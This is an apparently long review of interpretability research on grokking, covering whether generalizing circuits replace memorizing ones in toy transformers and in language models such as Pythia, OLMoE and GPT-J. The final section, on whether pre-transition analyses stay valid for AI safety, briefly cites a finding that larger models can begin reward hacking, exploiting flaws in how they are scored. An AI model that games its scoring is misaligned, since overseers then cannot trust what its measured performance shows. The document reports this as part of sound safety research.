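Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts of this kind, with 20 random facts about each of 2,000 entities. The training set contained every fact by itself, plus about 274,000 two-hop questions with their answers. None of these questions used the *held-out facts*, which made up 5% of the total.

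The network fitted its training set after about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on unseen two-hop questions built from the other 95% of facts had reached only 9.2%. That accuracy came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps.

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced one internal value at a time with its counterpart from a slightly different question and counted how often the answer changed. They also read the values with the logit lens. The circuit has two parts:

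1. The first five layers look up the first fact. By layer 5, the values at the position of "wife" represent Michelle.
2. The last three layers combine Michelle with "born in" and look up the second fact.

The second part formed late. When the network had just fitted its training set, replacing the values that represent the bridge entity had little effect on its answers, but the effect grew smoothly during grokking. Wang and colleagues infer that the network had mostly been linking whole questions directly to their answers. Du and colleagues found, using wrong labels, that memorization doesn't always bypass the bridge entity.

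The first part was there much earlier, with layer 5 already representing the bridge entity when training accuracy levelled off. This is partly to be expected, because the network processes text from left to right, so its values at "wife" are the same whether or not "born in" follows. To complete "Barack's wife is", it has to output Michelle from that same position. Any network that has learned the fact must therefore represent Michelle there, at least by its last layer.

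A network can represent the bridge entity before it can use it to answer the question. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) could read the bridge entity from a similar network in 92% of cases during memorization. They then copied the values for one question's bridge entity into another question. For example, if Michelle replaces Adam's teacher as the bridge entity in "Adam's teacher lives in", the network should answer with the place where Michelle lives. The swap almost never worked during memorization, but it did after the network had generalized.

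Late training probably reworks the first hop into a form that the second hop can use, so a missing second hop may not fully explain the early failures. Ye and colleagues found that the values for the same bridge entity, reached from different questions, were scattered at first and formed clusters as the network generalized. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a similar alignment, which began before test accuracy rose.

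There is good evidence that the generalizing circuit takes over from memorization, especially since Wang and colleagues traced the circuit on training questions, for which the network already had memorized answers. The claim that the circuit is newly built holds for the second hop but much less for the first. They didn't test whether the memorized answers were removed, for example by erasing the bridge entity in the grokked network and checking whether the network still did better on trained questions than on unseen ones.

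### Why the second hop forms

Wang and colleagues attribute the takeover to circuit efficiency, but they count stored facts instead of measuring the parameter norm. A memorizing circuit has to store all the facts and two-hop answers, which is about 314,000 items in the run described above. The generalizing circuit stores at most two copies of each fact, one for each hop, so it needs no more than 80,000 items.

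That run had 7.2 two-hop questions for every fact that could appear in them. With 18 per fact, the memorizing circuit would have to store 724,000 items, while the generalizing circuit would still store at most 80,000. At that ratio, the network reached 96.7% on unseen questions before it had finished fitting its training set. Stronger weight decay also sped up generalization, as the theory predicts.

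When Wang and colleagues changed the number of entities but kept the ratio fixed, the gap between fitting the training set and generalizing stayed about the same. They take this as evidence against a critical dataset size, but it is consistent with the reasoning behind that idea. In modular addition, the rule needs the same capacity however many examples there are. In their task, the generalizing circuit also has to store facts, so adding entities increases the capacity both circuits need in the same proportion.

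The need for two copies also explains why the network could not answer two-hop questions built from held-out facts, even after 2 million steps. The second fact would have to be in the upper layers, and nothing in training had favored storing it there.

Networks that learned to compare two entities, for example by age, also grokked but avoided this problem. They looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so they needed only one copy of each fact and could compare held-out facts too. More of this circuit was new, since layer 5 came to represent the two values only gradually during grokking. This may be because the comparison questions named the attribute before the entities, while the single facts named the entity first, so the network couldn't reuse its existing lookup unchanged.

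### When late training adds facts to an existing circuit

If networks fail on held-out facts because they store them in the wrong layers, using the same layers twice should help. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* with a block of four layers. Networks that applied the block once never learned to answer two-hop questions built from held-out facts. Those that applied it twice learned to in about 7,000 passes through the data, and those that applied it four times in about 2,000. In the run they examined most closely, the network learned this only after it had almost mastered the other unseen questions.

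He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, a different group from the He and colleagues who studied modular addition, examined what changes in this last stage. They also used 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, with 5% held out, and trained a transformer that shares weights across layers. It went through three stages:

| Stage | Training steps |
|---|---|
| The network fits its training set | Up to about 100,000 |
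| The right bridge entity starts to appear consistently in the middle layers for questions built from held-out facts | The next 200,000 |
| The network learns to use that bridge entity to reach the answer | Stable after about 1 million |

Kaiyu He and colleagues trained another network with extra two-hop questions, each combining a held-out fact with an ordinary one. The test questions were still new because they combined two held-out facts. Within 300,000 steps, whenever the network answered a test question correctly, the right bridge entity appeared in its middle layers. The researchers conclude that grokked and non-grokked networks use the same reasoning path, which forms early, and that late training only brings more facts into it.

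This is plausible, but the evidence that the paths are the same comes mainly from the logit lens. Relying on that is risky because Ye and colleagues' experiment showed that a bridge entity can be readable before the network can use it. A later test, in which both networks were about equally good at using new facts, provides better support.

The experiment also had little memorization to replace. Kaiyu He and colleagues used 18 two-hop questions per fact, the ratio at which Wang and colleagues' network generalized almost without delay. No network had memorized answers to the questions about held-out facts, because those questions were not in its training set. The late stage therefore extended an existing circuit, which is evidence against a new circuit forming at that stage. The experiment provides no evidence that a circuit took over from memorized answers or that those answers were removed.

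One training set, in which the extra questions used held-out facts only in the second hop, produced the grokking curve without the circuit. Accuracy on the test questions still rose late, but the logit lens did not show the right bridge entity in the middle layers when the network answered. The lens might have missed a bridge entity in an unfamiliar form, but this "fake grokked" network also did worse in the later test, in which it memorized new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones.

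For that test, the researchers trained each network further on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old facts, and the two-hop questions that could be built from the old facts. Networks with the circuit could use a new fact in the first hop almost immediately. When the new fact belonged in the second hop, they found the right bridge entity but failed to complete the answer. Sharing weights lets both hops use one copy of a fact, but the network still needs either another long period of training or many more two-hop examples.

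Kaiyu He and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search widely for other training sets that produce fake grokking, because their runs often took over a million steps. They also acknowledge that their results apply only to transformers that share weights, not to the standard kind that Wang and colleagues studied.

*DiscoLoop* (2026) comes closer to testing whether memorization is removed. It describes a fully trained transformer that applies the same layers twice and answers all its two-hop training questions correctly. Reading out the answer after the first pass showed no sign that the network had memorized these questions as wholes. Since both passes use the same weights, a memorized shortcut would probably have worked on the first pass. Little memorization was therefore left at the end of training, although there may never have been much to remove.

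### In-context learning can fade

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks to label a handwritten character after seeing a sequence of eight labeled ones. The networks could find a matching character in the sequence and copy its label, which is in-context learning. They could also recall the label from their weights, because each kind of character always had the same label during training. To tell the two strategies apart, the researchers tested the networks on sequences in which every label was 0 or 1, assigned at random, so only the sequence could give the answer.

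In-context learning appeared first and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. Singh and colleagues describe this as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, because the network ends up with the less general solution. A moderate penalty on weight size prevented the fading for as long as they trained. This suggests that in-context learning needs a smaller parameter norm than recall from the weights, which fits the circuit-efficiency theory fairly well. The penalty keeps the network using the circuit with the smaller norm, but without it some other advantage can determine which circuit the network ends up using.

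Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced the change in a smaller network with two attention layers, using prompts that each contained two labelled characters. The network ended up with a hybrid strategy. It still chose one of the two labels in the prompt, but it picked the one its weights associated with the character it was asked to label, even if the prompt attached that label to the other character.

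Swapping the two labels showed which strategy determined the network's predictions. Early in training, the predictions followed the swapped labels, but later the swap no longer affected them. This is clear evidence that one strategy replaced the other. The change was gradual, with both strategies present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

Only half of the circuit changed. In-context learning here relies on an *induction circuit*, which works in two steps:

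1. A head in the first layer attends to the previous position, so each label also carries information about the character before it.
2. A head in the second layer looks for a label whose character matches the new one, and copies that label to the output.

In the hybrid strategy, the second layer does almost the same job as before, but the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead of the previous one.

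The researchers confirmed this by mixing checkpoints. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the network still went through in-context learning and then the hybrid strategy, much as it had originally. When they froze the first layer, the network's behaviour stopped changing. Training therefore dismantled the first half of the old circuit by giving its heads a new function but kept the second half, so the evidence supports replacement only in the first layer.

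The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from the finished hybrid network. The hybrid network had once learned in context, which could have influenced the result, so they repeated the experiment with second layers from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy. These worked too, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training.

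In-context learning could persist even without a weight penalty, when the matching character in the prompt was the same image as the one to be labelled rather than another drawing of that character. The training data therefore help determine which circuit the model keeps using.

### Memorizing and generalizing from sequences

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found separate circuits for memorizing and generalizing. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities.

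Memorizing here means storing the tables of the training chains rather than individual sequences. A network that memorizes identifies which chain a sequence came from and uses that chain's table. A network that generalizes estimates the table from the sequence itself, so it can also handle chains that were not in the training data.

The researchers traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average. The network generalizes with an induction circuit, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and checks what followed them. It memorizes with what Gibson and colleagues call a *task recognition head*. The head averages information about pairs of neighbouring states into a summary that identifies the chain, and an MLP combines this summary with the current state to predict the next one. When the researchers replaced one chain's summary with another's,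 the network's predictions followed the second chain's table.

The number of training chains determined which circuit formed and whether it lasted:

| Number of training chains | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network memorizes and does not form an induction circuit |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The induction circuit forms first, and memorization later takes over |
| More than about 7,000 | The induction circuit forms and should remain in control |

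The network does not memorize first and build the induction circuit later in any of these ranges, although the usual account of grokking would require that order. In the middle range, memorization replaces the induction circuit. This happens because memorizing gives a lower training loss, not because of circuit efficiency. The network needs less of a sequence to recognize a familiar chain than to estimate a new table.

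The lower threshold depends on which circuit learns faster. Slowing down the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, which makes memorizing easier, raised the threshold about tenfold. These effects resemble Song and Ye's result for modular division, where relative learning speeds determined whether memorization came first. Close to the threshold, the outcome also varied with the random seed. With 94 chains, some networks formed the induction circuit early, while others still had not after 50,000 steps.

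The upper threshold seems to depend on how many tables the network can store and retrieve. Gibson and colleagues did not observe it directly. They estimated it from the time between the appearance of the induction circuit and the takeover by memorization, which grows roughly as

1 / (7,000 − K)²

where K is the number of training chains. Halving the distance to the threshold therefore makes the wait about four times as long. A second estimate, from the share of chains that networks had memorized, puts the threshold nearer 5,000.

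Takeover is well supported in the middle range, where the network's predictions changed from those of an ideal generalizer towards those of an ideal memorizer. The circuits are only partly separate, because both use first-layer attention to the previous state. The second layer changes from searching for matches to averaging over the whole sequence, so the generalizing circuit probably doesn't stay intact. In Singh and colleagues' network, by contrast, the first layer changed while the second stayed the same.

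The same kind of circuit can memorize or generalize, depending on its size and training data, so its structure does not always show which it does. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network with only a task recognition head. With enough training chains and a large enough summary, the network also made good predictions for new chains.

### Grokking in a diffusion model

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can also grok, although the known example is again modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) represented the numbers 0 to 22 with images of the letters A to W. The network received the images for a and b and had to draw the letter for a + b modulo 23.

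With one image per letter, the network first memorized the training pairs and generalized much later. The trained network multiplied waves at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9, as the clock algorithm requires. With 256 images per letter, a one-layer network grokked only after the researchers added a feedforward layer before attention. The added layer sorted the varied drawings by letter.

Kim and colleagues showed that a similar generalizing circuit can form in a very different kind of model. However, they focused on the finished network and did not trace what happened to the memorizing circuit, so their work does not test takeover, removal or new construction.

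## Does anything similar happen when large language models are trained?

No study has yet clearly shown a generalizing circuit replacing a memorizing one while a large language model learns from ordinary text. One study reports grokking in such a model, but it uses a much looser definition of memorization than the toy experiments. Studies that follow particular skills through training mostly find that the mechanisms behind them grow gradually, although the parts of the model that carry out those mechanisms can change a good deal.

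Most of this work is about *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. This research depends on developers publishing their checkpoints, so it covers fairly small open models.

### How pretraining differs from the toy experiments

| | Toy networks that grok | Language-model pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A few thousand examples, repeated thousands of times | Hundreds of billions of tokens or more, mostly used about once |
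| Training loss | Falls almost to zero | Stays well above zero |
| Weight decay | Often the main force on the weights after memorization | Competes with errors on new text until the end |
| Task | One closed table or rule | Many tasks at once, with no complete list of questions |
| Solutions | One memorized and one general, far apart | Often many partly general rules |

Repetition is probably the most important difference. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied trained on each pair 40,000 times. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) point out in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that a model often sees each passage only about once during pretraining. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied bracket strings.) Storing one passage does little to lower the loss on the next, so memorizing helps less.

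The circuit-efficiency theory similarly suggests that a model should learn a rule without a long delay when its training text contains many examples of the pattern, as the toy networks did when they had plenty of data. But if a fact doesn't follow from any rule, the model has to memorize it.

Pretraining generally uses weight decay too, but a language model is continually trained on text that it predicts imperfectly, so the loss never becomes small enough for weight decay to dominate training as it does in the toy networks.

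The last condition, that no circuits lie between the memorizing and the generalizing ones, looks doubtful for language models. In the best-studied case, arithmetic, they seem to rely largely on such intermediate rules.

The conditions of the toy experiments could still hold for small parts of the data. There are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, and the common ones presumably recur many times. If grokking happens in pretraining, it should therefore be local, affecting some skills at some times. Ziyue Li and colleagues report this kind of grokking.

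### The OLMoE study

The researchers studied OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It is a *mixture of experts*, meaning that each layer contains many small networks (the experts) and a router sends each token to only a few of them. At ten evenly spaced checkpoints, they compared the model's loss on training passages with its score on benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry.

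If ℓ(t) is the average loss per token on a passage at step t, and T is the last checkpoint, the passage counts as memorized from step t when

ℓ(t) ≤ ε and |ℓ(t) − ℓ(T)| ≤ δ

at that checkpoint and every later one. They set δ to 0.05 and adjusted ε for each domain so that 20–25% of the passages qualified before the end of training.

The researchers counted a benchmark question as generalized once the model began answering it correctly and made at most one later error. Raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly, so the researchers briefly fine-tuned each one before testing it. They also dropped the 10% of questions the model was most likely to have seen in training.

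Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized a certain number of passages, and this number was much larger for mathematics and code than for the other domains. The researchers then grouped passages by when the model memorized them and questions by when it generalized to them, and paired the groups with the most similar text. In the four mathematical pairs they show, the loss on the passages leveled off before accuracy on the questions rose sharply. The delay tended to be longer for passages that took longer to memorize. They call this pattern *local grokking*.

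The grouping itself produces much of this pattern. If a group contains the questions that the model answers reliably from step 400,000 onwards, its accuracy has to leap at about that step, whatever the cause. Similarly, a group of passages whose loss settles at step 200,000 has to show a plateau from then on. Side by side, the two results look like grokking, even if the passages had no influence on the model's answers.

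Pairing by text similarity is meant to rule this out, but the groups within a domain all cover the same subject, so their average similarities may differ very little. A useful control would pair the groups at random within each domain. If the delays were similar, they would not be evidence of a link between particular passages and particular questions.

### Is low loss memorization?

A passage can meet this definition even if the model hasn't memorized it in any ordinary sense. For organic chemistry, Ziyue Li and colleagues tried values of ε from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 1.5 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 22%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%. A model that had learned chemistry and English well from other text could plausibly do as well on a passage it had never seen.

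They partly concede this. In a single pass, the loss on a passage can settle before the model has trained on it, and they accept that earlier work might have called this generalization. Showing memorization in the sense of the toy experiments would require comparing the loss on each passage with the loss on unseen passages from the same source, or comparing the loss on one passage shortly before and after the model trained on it. Without a gap in one of these comparisons, there is no reason to assume a memorizing circuit.

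The benchmark scores could also lag for the simpler reason that small improvements add up when an answer needs many correct steps. A drop of 0.05 in loss counts as no change, but over 100 tokens it makes a passage about 150 times as probable. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 12% of the time, and at 98% per step this rises to 67%. Steady progress on one skill could therefore produce a late jump in the benchmark while the loss looked flat.

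A stricter test of memorization gives a much lower rate. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, gave the small model GPT-Neo-125M the first 50 tokens of each of about 16 million Wikipedia passages from its training data. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 4,047 of them, or about one in 4,000. Larger models would probably reproduce more, but much of the gap between this rate and OLMoE's 20–25% must come from the different definitions of memorization.

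Lasy and colleagues then looked for the circuits behind this recall. They shortened each prompt until the model was about to diverge from the memorized text. In one example, the memorized biography reads "is a Polish weightlifter. He", but the model continues with "who" after "weightlifter". By swapping internal values between such prompts, they found circuits that each used at most 5% of the model's connections and preserved at least 85% of its behaviour on the task.

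Circuits that could start the recall of a passage could also continue it, but some circuits could only continue it. Components that blocked recall worked on code, emails and web pages as well as on Wikipedia, while those that triggered recall were more specific to one kind of text.

These circuits come from a fully trained model that also writes new sentences, so memorization and generalization coexist at the end of its training. However, the example passages are very formulaic, and a model could guess part of such a biography from its format. Even under the strict definition, then, recalling a text is hard to distinguish from predicting it.

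### What the routing measures show

Ziyue Li and colleagues also looked inside OLMoE, at the path each passage takes through the experts. In every layer, they ranked the experts by how much weight the router gave them and kept the top ones until these accounted for 70% of the total. The resulting list is the passage's *pathway*. They used two measures:

- **Pathway distance** is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one passage's pathway into another's.
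- **Pathway consistency** compares the experts chosen in neighbouring layers, using the cosine similarity of the router weights that select them. The printed formula gives lower values for smoother pathways, but the reported correlations treat higher values as smoother, so one of the two presumably has the wrong sign.

Early in training, almost all passages took the same route. The routes diverged as the loss fell. After the loss on a group of passages settled, their routes became more alike again, and each route became smoother from layer to layer. The convergence was strongest in the early layers, but routes in the final layer grew further apart.

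Some controls suggest that this is a real reorganization within each subject. Routes for mathematical passages did not steadily approach those for code, so the whole model was not simply becoming more uniform. How evenly the router spread its choices explained only about 6% of the variation in distance. A much smaller mixture-of-experts model with 55 million parameters showed the same trends.

Across checkpoints, pathway distance correlated with benchmark accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98, and consistency at between 0.92 and 0.99. Training loss correlated much more weakly. But the comparison covers only the checkpoints after accuracy began to rise. For mathematics, the rank correlations have exactly the values that four checkpoints with one tie would produce. With so few points, almost any measure that moves steadily in one direction will correlate strongly with a rising score.

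Even a perfect correlation would not show that the model had built a new circuit, because a pathway records which experts the model uses but not what they compute. The experts' weights settled more slowly than the router's, so a stable pathway could run through experts whose function was still changing. A changed pathway could also lead to a different expert that does the same job. The distance between pathways was also low at the very start, when the model could do almost nothing, so similar pathways alone do not indicate a shared rule.

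The accompanying theorem doesn't fill this gap. It bounds a one-layer model's error in terms of how complex its routing is, but it assumes the router stays fixed, whereas the observed change is in the routing.

Testing whether one circuit replaces another would require ablation. One could identify the experts that the model used for a group of passages when its loss on them first settled, delete those experts at later checkpoints, and measure the effect on those passages and on related questions. If performance fell on the passages but not on the questions, that would be some evidence for two circuits. The routing results are equally consistent with two circuits and with a single mechanism that training gradually refines.

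### How language models add

Arithmetic allows a closer comparison because the toy circuit for addition is well understood. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on ordinary sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively. As Kantamneni and Tegmark note, Zhou and colleagues had already found in 2024 that a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on arithmetic uses waves to add.

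All three models represent a number partly as a position on several circles and partly as a position on a line. One circle with a line through it forms a helix, like a spiral staircase, and the researchers call the whole arrangement a generalized helix:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a matrix fitted to the model's internal values and T is the *period*, the number of steps in a full turn. Unlike the toy networks' frequencies, which vary with the random seed, these periods follow decimal notation: a circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and one with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

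The different periods help rule out different wrong answers. Suppose a model scored possible answers as the toy network does, with equal weight on each circle. The right answer would score 4. An answer off by 1 would score only 1.12, mostly because of the circle with period 2, but an answer off by 10 would score 3.81, because it differs from the right answer only on the circle with period 100. In GPT-J, the waves with longer periods were stronger, which would help prevent the second kind of error.

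To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum and replaced its internal values for the first number with values for a different number. They measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. They compared the effect of using the original values with the effect of using a helix or one of two alternatives with the same number of dimensions. One alternative keeps the directions in which the values vary most (principal components), and the other is a polynomial.

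| Problem | Original values | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

The helix recovers 86% of the full effect for addition. It recovers less for division and multiplication, so the models' representations of numbers must contain something else that matters for these problems.

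In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the position where the answer will appear. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine these into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that helix into logits. The researchers conclude that the models use the clock algorithm.

There is good evidence that the language models represent the sum as a helix, but it doesn't establish how the MLPs produce that helix. The pizza algorithm also ends with waves in a + b, so the models could be using either algorithm or a mixture.

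Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argue that the models have no single algorithm for arithmetic, only a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds when the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of answers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls in a certain range, and each of these neurons adds a little support for the correct answer, 158.

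About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's performance, and 91% of these neurons matched a rule the researchers could name. Deleting all the neurons for one kind of rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems those rules covered, and by less on other problems.

The two accounts may largely describe the same thing. A neuron that responds only near the peak of a wave with period 10 seems to implement a rule about last digits, and one that responds to part of a wave with period 100 seems to implement a rule about ranges. Kantamneni and Tegmark also used helices to fit the inputs of individual neurons in GPT-J. A similar ambiguity arose in the toy networks, where neurons that compute waves also pick out approximate cosets.

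If the neurons all use one set of circles, the models have an imperfect version of a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues instead regard the waves as only part of a larger collection of mechanisms. The models' errors give this view some support, since an exact algorithm would not get a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. On either account, several mechanisms work in parallel and their outputs add up, and none has replaced the others.

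### Did the arithmetic mechanism replace an earlier one?

Nikankin and colleagues checked this directly in Pythia-6.9B by examining its final checkpoint, at step 143,000, and earlier ones every 10,000 steps back to step 23,000. The neurons in the final mechanism took on their roles gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, the ones already in place accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. The rest came from neurons that later lost their roles.

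They also looked for a competing mechanism by deleting the heuristic neurons that matched each problem. Deleting 25 per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every checkpoint. If a separate memorizing circuit could still answer these sums, the model should have gotten some of them right. This test applies much the same logic as excluded loss to a real language model, and the result is evidence against a memorizing circuit working alongside the heuristics.

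This doesn't rule out an earlier memorizing stage. Step 23,000 was the first of these checkpoints at which the model did arithmetic well, and it was already 16% of the way through training. Anything it had memorized earlier could have disappeared by then. Pythia's developers published many earlier checkpoints, so researchers could look for a memorizing stage in those. If the model began by memorizing, it should first get right the sums that are most common in its training text, and deleting the heuristic neurons should leave those answers intact.

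From step 23,000 on, Pythia's training mostly adds parts to a mechanism that already works, though it also replaces some of the less important ones. This part of training has no long delay like the one in the toy networks.

### What persists across pretraining

Skills other than arithmetic show more turnover, depending on what researchers count as the mechanism. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked several simple tasks as the Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens. In one task, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and *name-mover heads* copy the remaining name to the output.

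Name-mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, but not all of them lasted. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost that function at 30 billion, but the model kept solving the task. A head that predicts the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", also lost its function late in training, just as another head was acquiring it.

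The algorithm itself stayed much the same. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant effect passed through each of its steps. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer, and it did not shift dramatically when individual heads dropped out. This is almost the reverse of grokking, because the model kept the same algorithm while the parts that carried it out changed, with no corresponding gain in capability. A researcher who saw only the change in parts could easily mistake it for a new mechanism.

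Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, traced how OLMo-7B recalls 160 facts, such as national capitals and film directors, at 40 checkpoints and in the final model. The number of attention heads involved rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads that contributed to nearly all kinds of token were the most stable, and heads that contributed only to particular answers were the least stable.

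For these answer-specific heads, the overlap between the last of the 40 checkpoints and the final model was only 0.2, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the two sets were the same size, they would share a third of their heads. But the two models were far apart in training, at 838 billion and 2,731 billion tokens. Some of the apparent loss also came from heads becoming more widely useful, which removes them from this category. Hakimi and colleagues found that specialized heads often changed in this way. The MLPs were more stable than the heads.

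Overlap figures like this are hard to interpret without a baseline, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) provides two. Li and Subramani used two standard methods to extract circuits for six tasks in five fully trained models. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23 on average. With one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, because they shared many MLPs. A low overlap between checkpoints therefore doesn't prove that training rebuilt a mechanism, particularly if the method is noisy, and a high overlap may only reflect parts that the model uses for everything.

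In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained a *crosscoder* instead of comparing lists of heads. A crosscoder describes the internal values of several checkpoints with one shared set of features, so a feature can be strong at one checkpoint and absent at another. The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered for matching verbs to their subjects ("the keys are", not "the keys is").

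In Pythia-1B, accuracy on this task rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed level, but the features continued to change. A feature for the letters "-ans" had 53% of its total importance at 1 billion tokens, 33% at 4 billion and 15% at 286 billion. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its importance at 286 billion. The 4-billion and 286-billion checkpoints shared most of the highly important features, but each also had many of its own.

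Bayazit and colleagues describe a general shift from features for particular tokens to features for grammatical categories. The early features were closer to narrow rules than to memorized sentences. A detector for "-ans", for example, works on any plural with that ending, including words that were not in the training data, and broader rules later supplement or displace it. The researchers interpreted the features by hand and studied only one middle layer, where a feature could fade because the same computation had moved elsewhere in the model.

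Further training can also leave a circuit in place. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) identified a circuit of attention heads that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box. The same circuit achieved high accuracy in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

The strongest hint of a late rebuilding comes from OLMo-2-1B, which Li and Subramani followed through about 4 trillion tokens of training. In its final stage, the model trained on about 51 billion tokens of carefully chosen data while the learning rate fell. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition and from 38% to 98% on a multiple-choice task about colours. Before that stage, deleting the circuit reduced the model's accuracy on the task with John and Mary by 50–70%, beyond the loss from deleting random parts. Afterwards, the extra loss was only 9–13%.

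This could mean that the model had spread the task over more components or learned a second way to do it. But the researchers extracted a new circuit at each checkpoint, so the drop doesn't show what happened to the old one. The model also has only 272 components of the kind they deleted, and deleting even a few at random did considerable damage. Running the earlier circuit in the later model, as in the Llama-7B study, would show whether it still worked.

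## Would an analysis made before the transition have foreseen it, or outlived it?

The worry that a gain in capability can make an earlier description of a network false rests on three premises:

1. A network can gain a capability abruptly during training.
2. When it does, new machinery takes over from the machinery that researchers had described. Grokking would be evidence for this premise.
3. Nothing the researchers could have measured beforehand would have warned them.

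If all three hold, the description can become false without anyone noticing.

Nanda and colleagues begin their paper with examples of abrupt gains. One is a finding that making models only 30% larger can lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way it is scored. This compares models of different sizes, so it is weak evidence about a single network during training. For the second premise, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, gives the usual account of grokking, in which the generalizing circuit takes over and the memorizing one is then removed. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, supports part of the third premise. Loss and accuracy alone don't show whether a network that has memorized its training data is about to grok or will never generalize.

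Nanda and colleagues describe grokking as the gradual strengthening of a mechanism already in the weights, and they hope that understanding a mechanism will help researchers see transitions coming. They don't conclude that earlier findings stop holding after a transition. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions how far the example generalizes, arguing that outside algorithmic data, researchers have produced grokking only artificially, by making the initial weights far larger than normal. Tigges and colleagues' work on language models also counts against the idea that earlier findings stop holding, since their models largely kept the same algorithm while individual attention heads changed roles.

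### Three checkpoints in the main run

We can test this on the main modular-addition run by imagining that an analyst had stopped it at step 1,000, 5,000 or 12,000 and described the network's internals.

At step 1,000, the network is still memorizing. It does badly on new sums, its weights are not yet concentrated on a few frequencies, and deleting the five frequencies that matter later does little damage. An analyst would reasonably conclude that the network looks up stored answers.

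At step 5,000, the ordinary training and test curves still look like overfitting. But the excluded loss (computed without the key frequencies) has been rising for more than 3,000 steps, and the restricted loss (computed with only those frequencies) has started to fall, so the new circuit already contributes to the network's predictions. Keeping only the key frequencies also improves the network's accuracy at this step.

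By step 12,000, the network answers nearly all new sums correctly and is partway through cleanup. The analyst could already describe the clock algorithm in much the same form it has at step 40,000.

The table compares what the analyst might have written at each point in training with the finished network. The verdicts are based on the curves that Nanda and colleagues published, not on a separate analysis of each checkpoint.

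| Subject of the statement | Written at step 1,000 | Written at step 5,000 | Written at step 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular weights | Mostly false by the end | Mostly false by the end | Roughly true for weights that carry the key frequencies |
| The mechanism in use | False: stored answers no longer produce the output | Half true: the waves remain, but the stored answers lose their role | True |
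| How the network represents numbers | False if it says that no few frequencies stand out | True of the key frequencies, but many others later fade | True |

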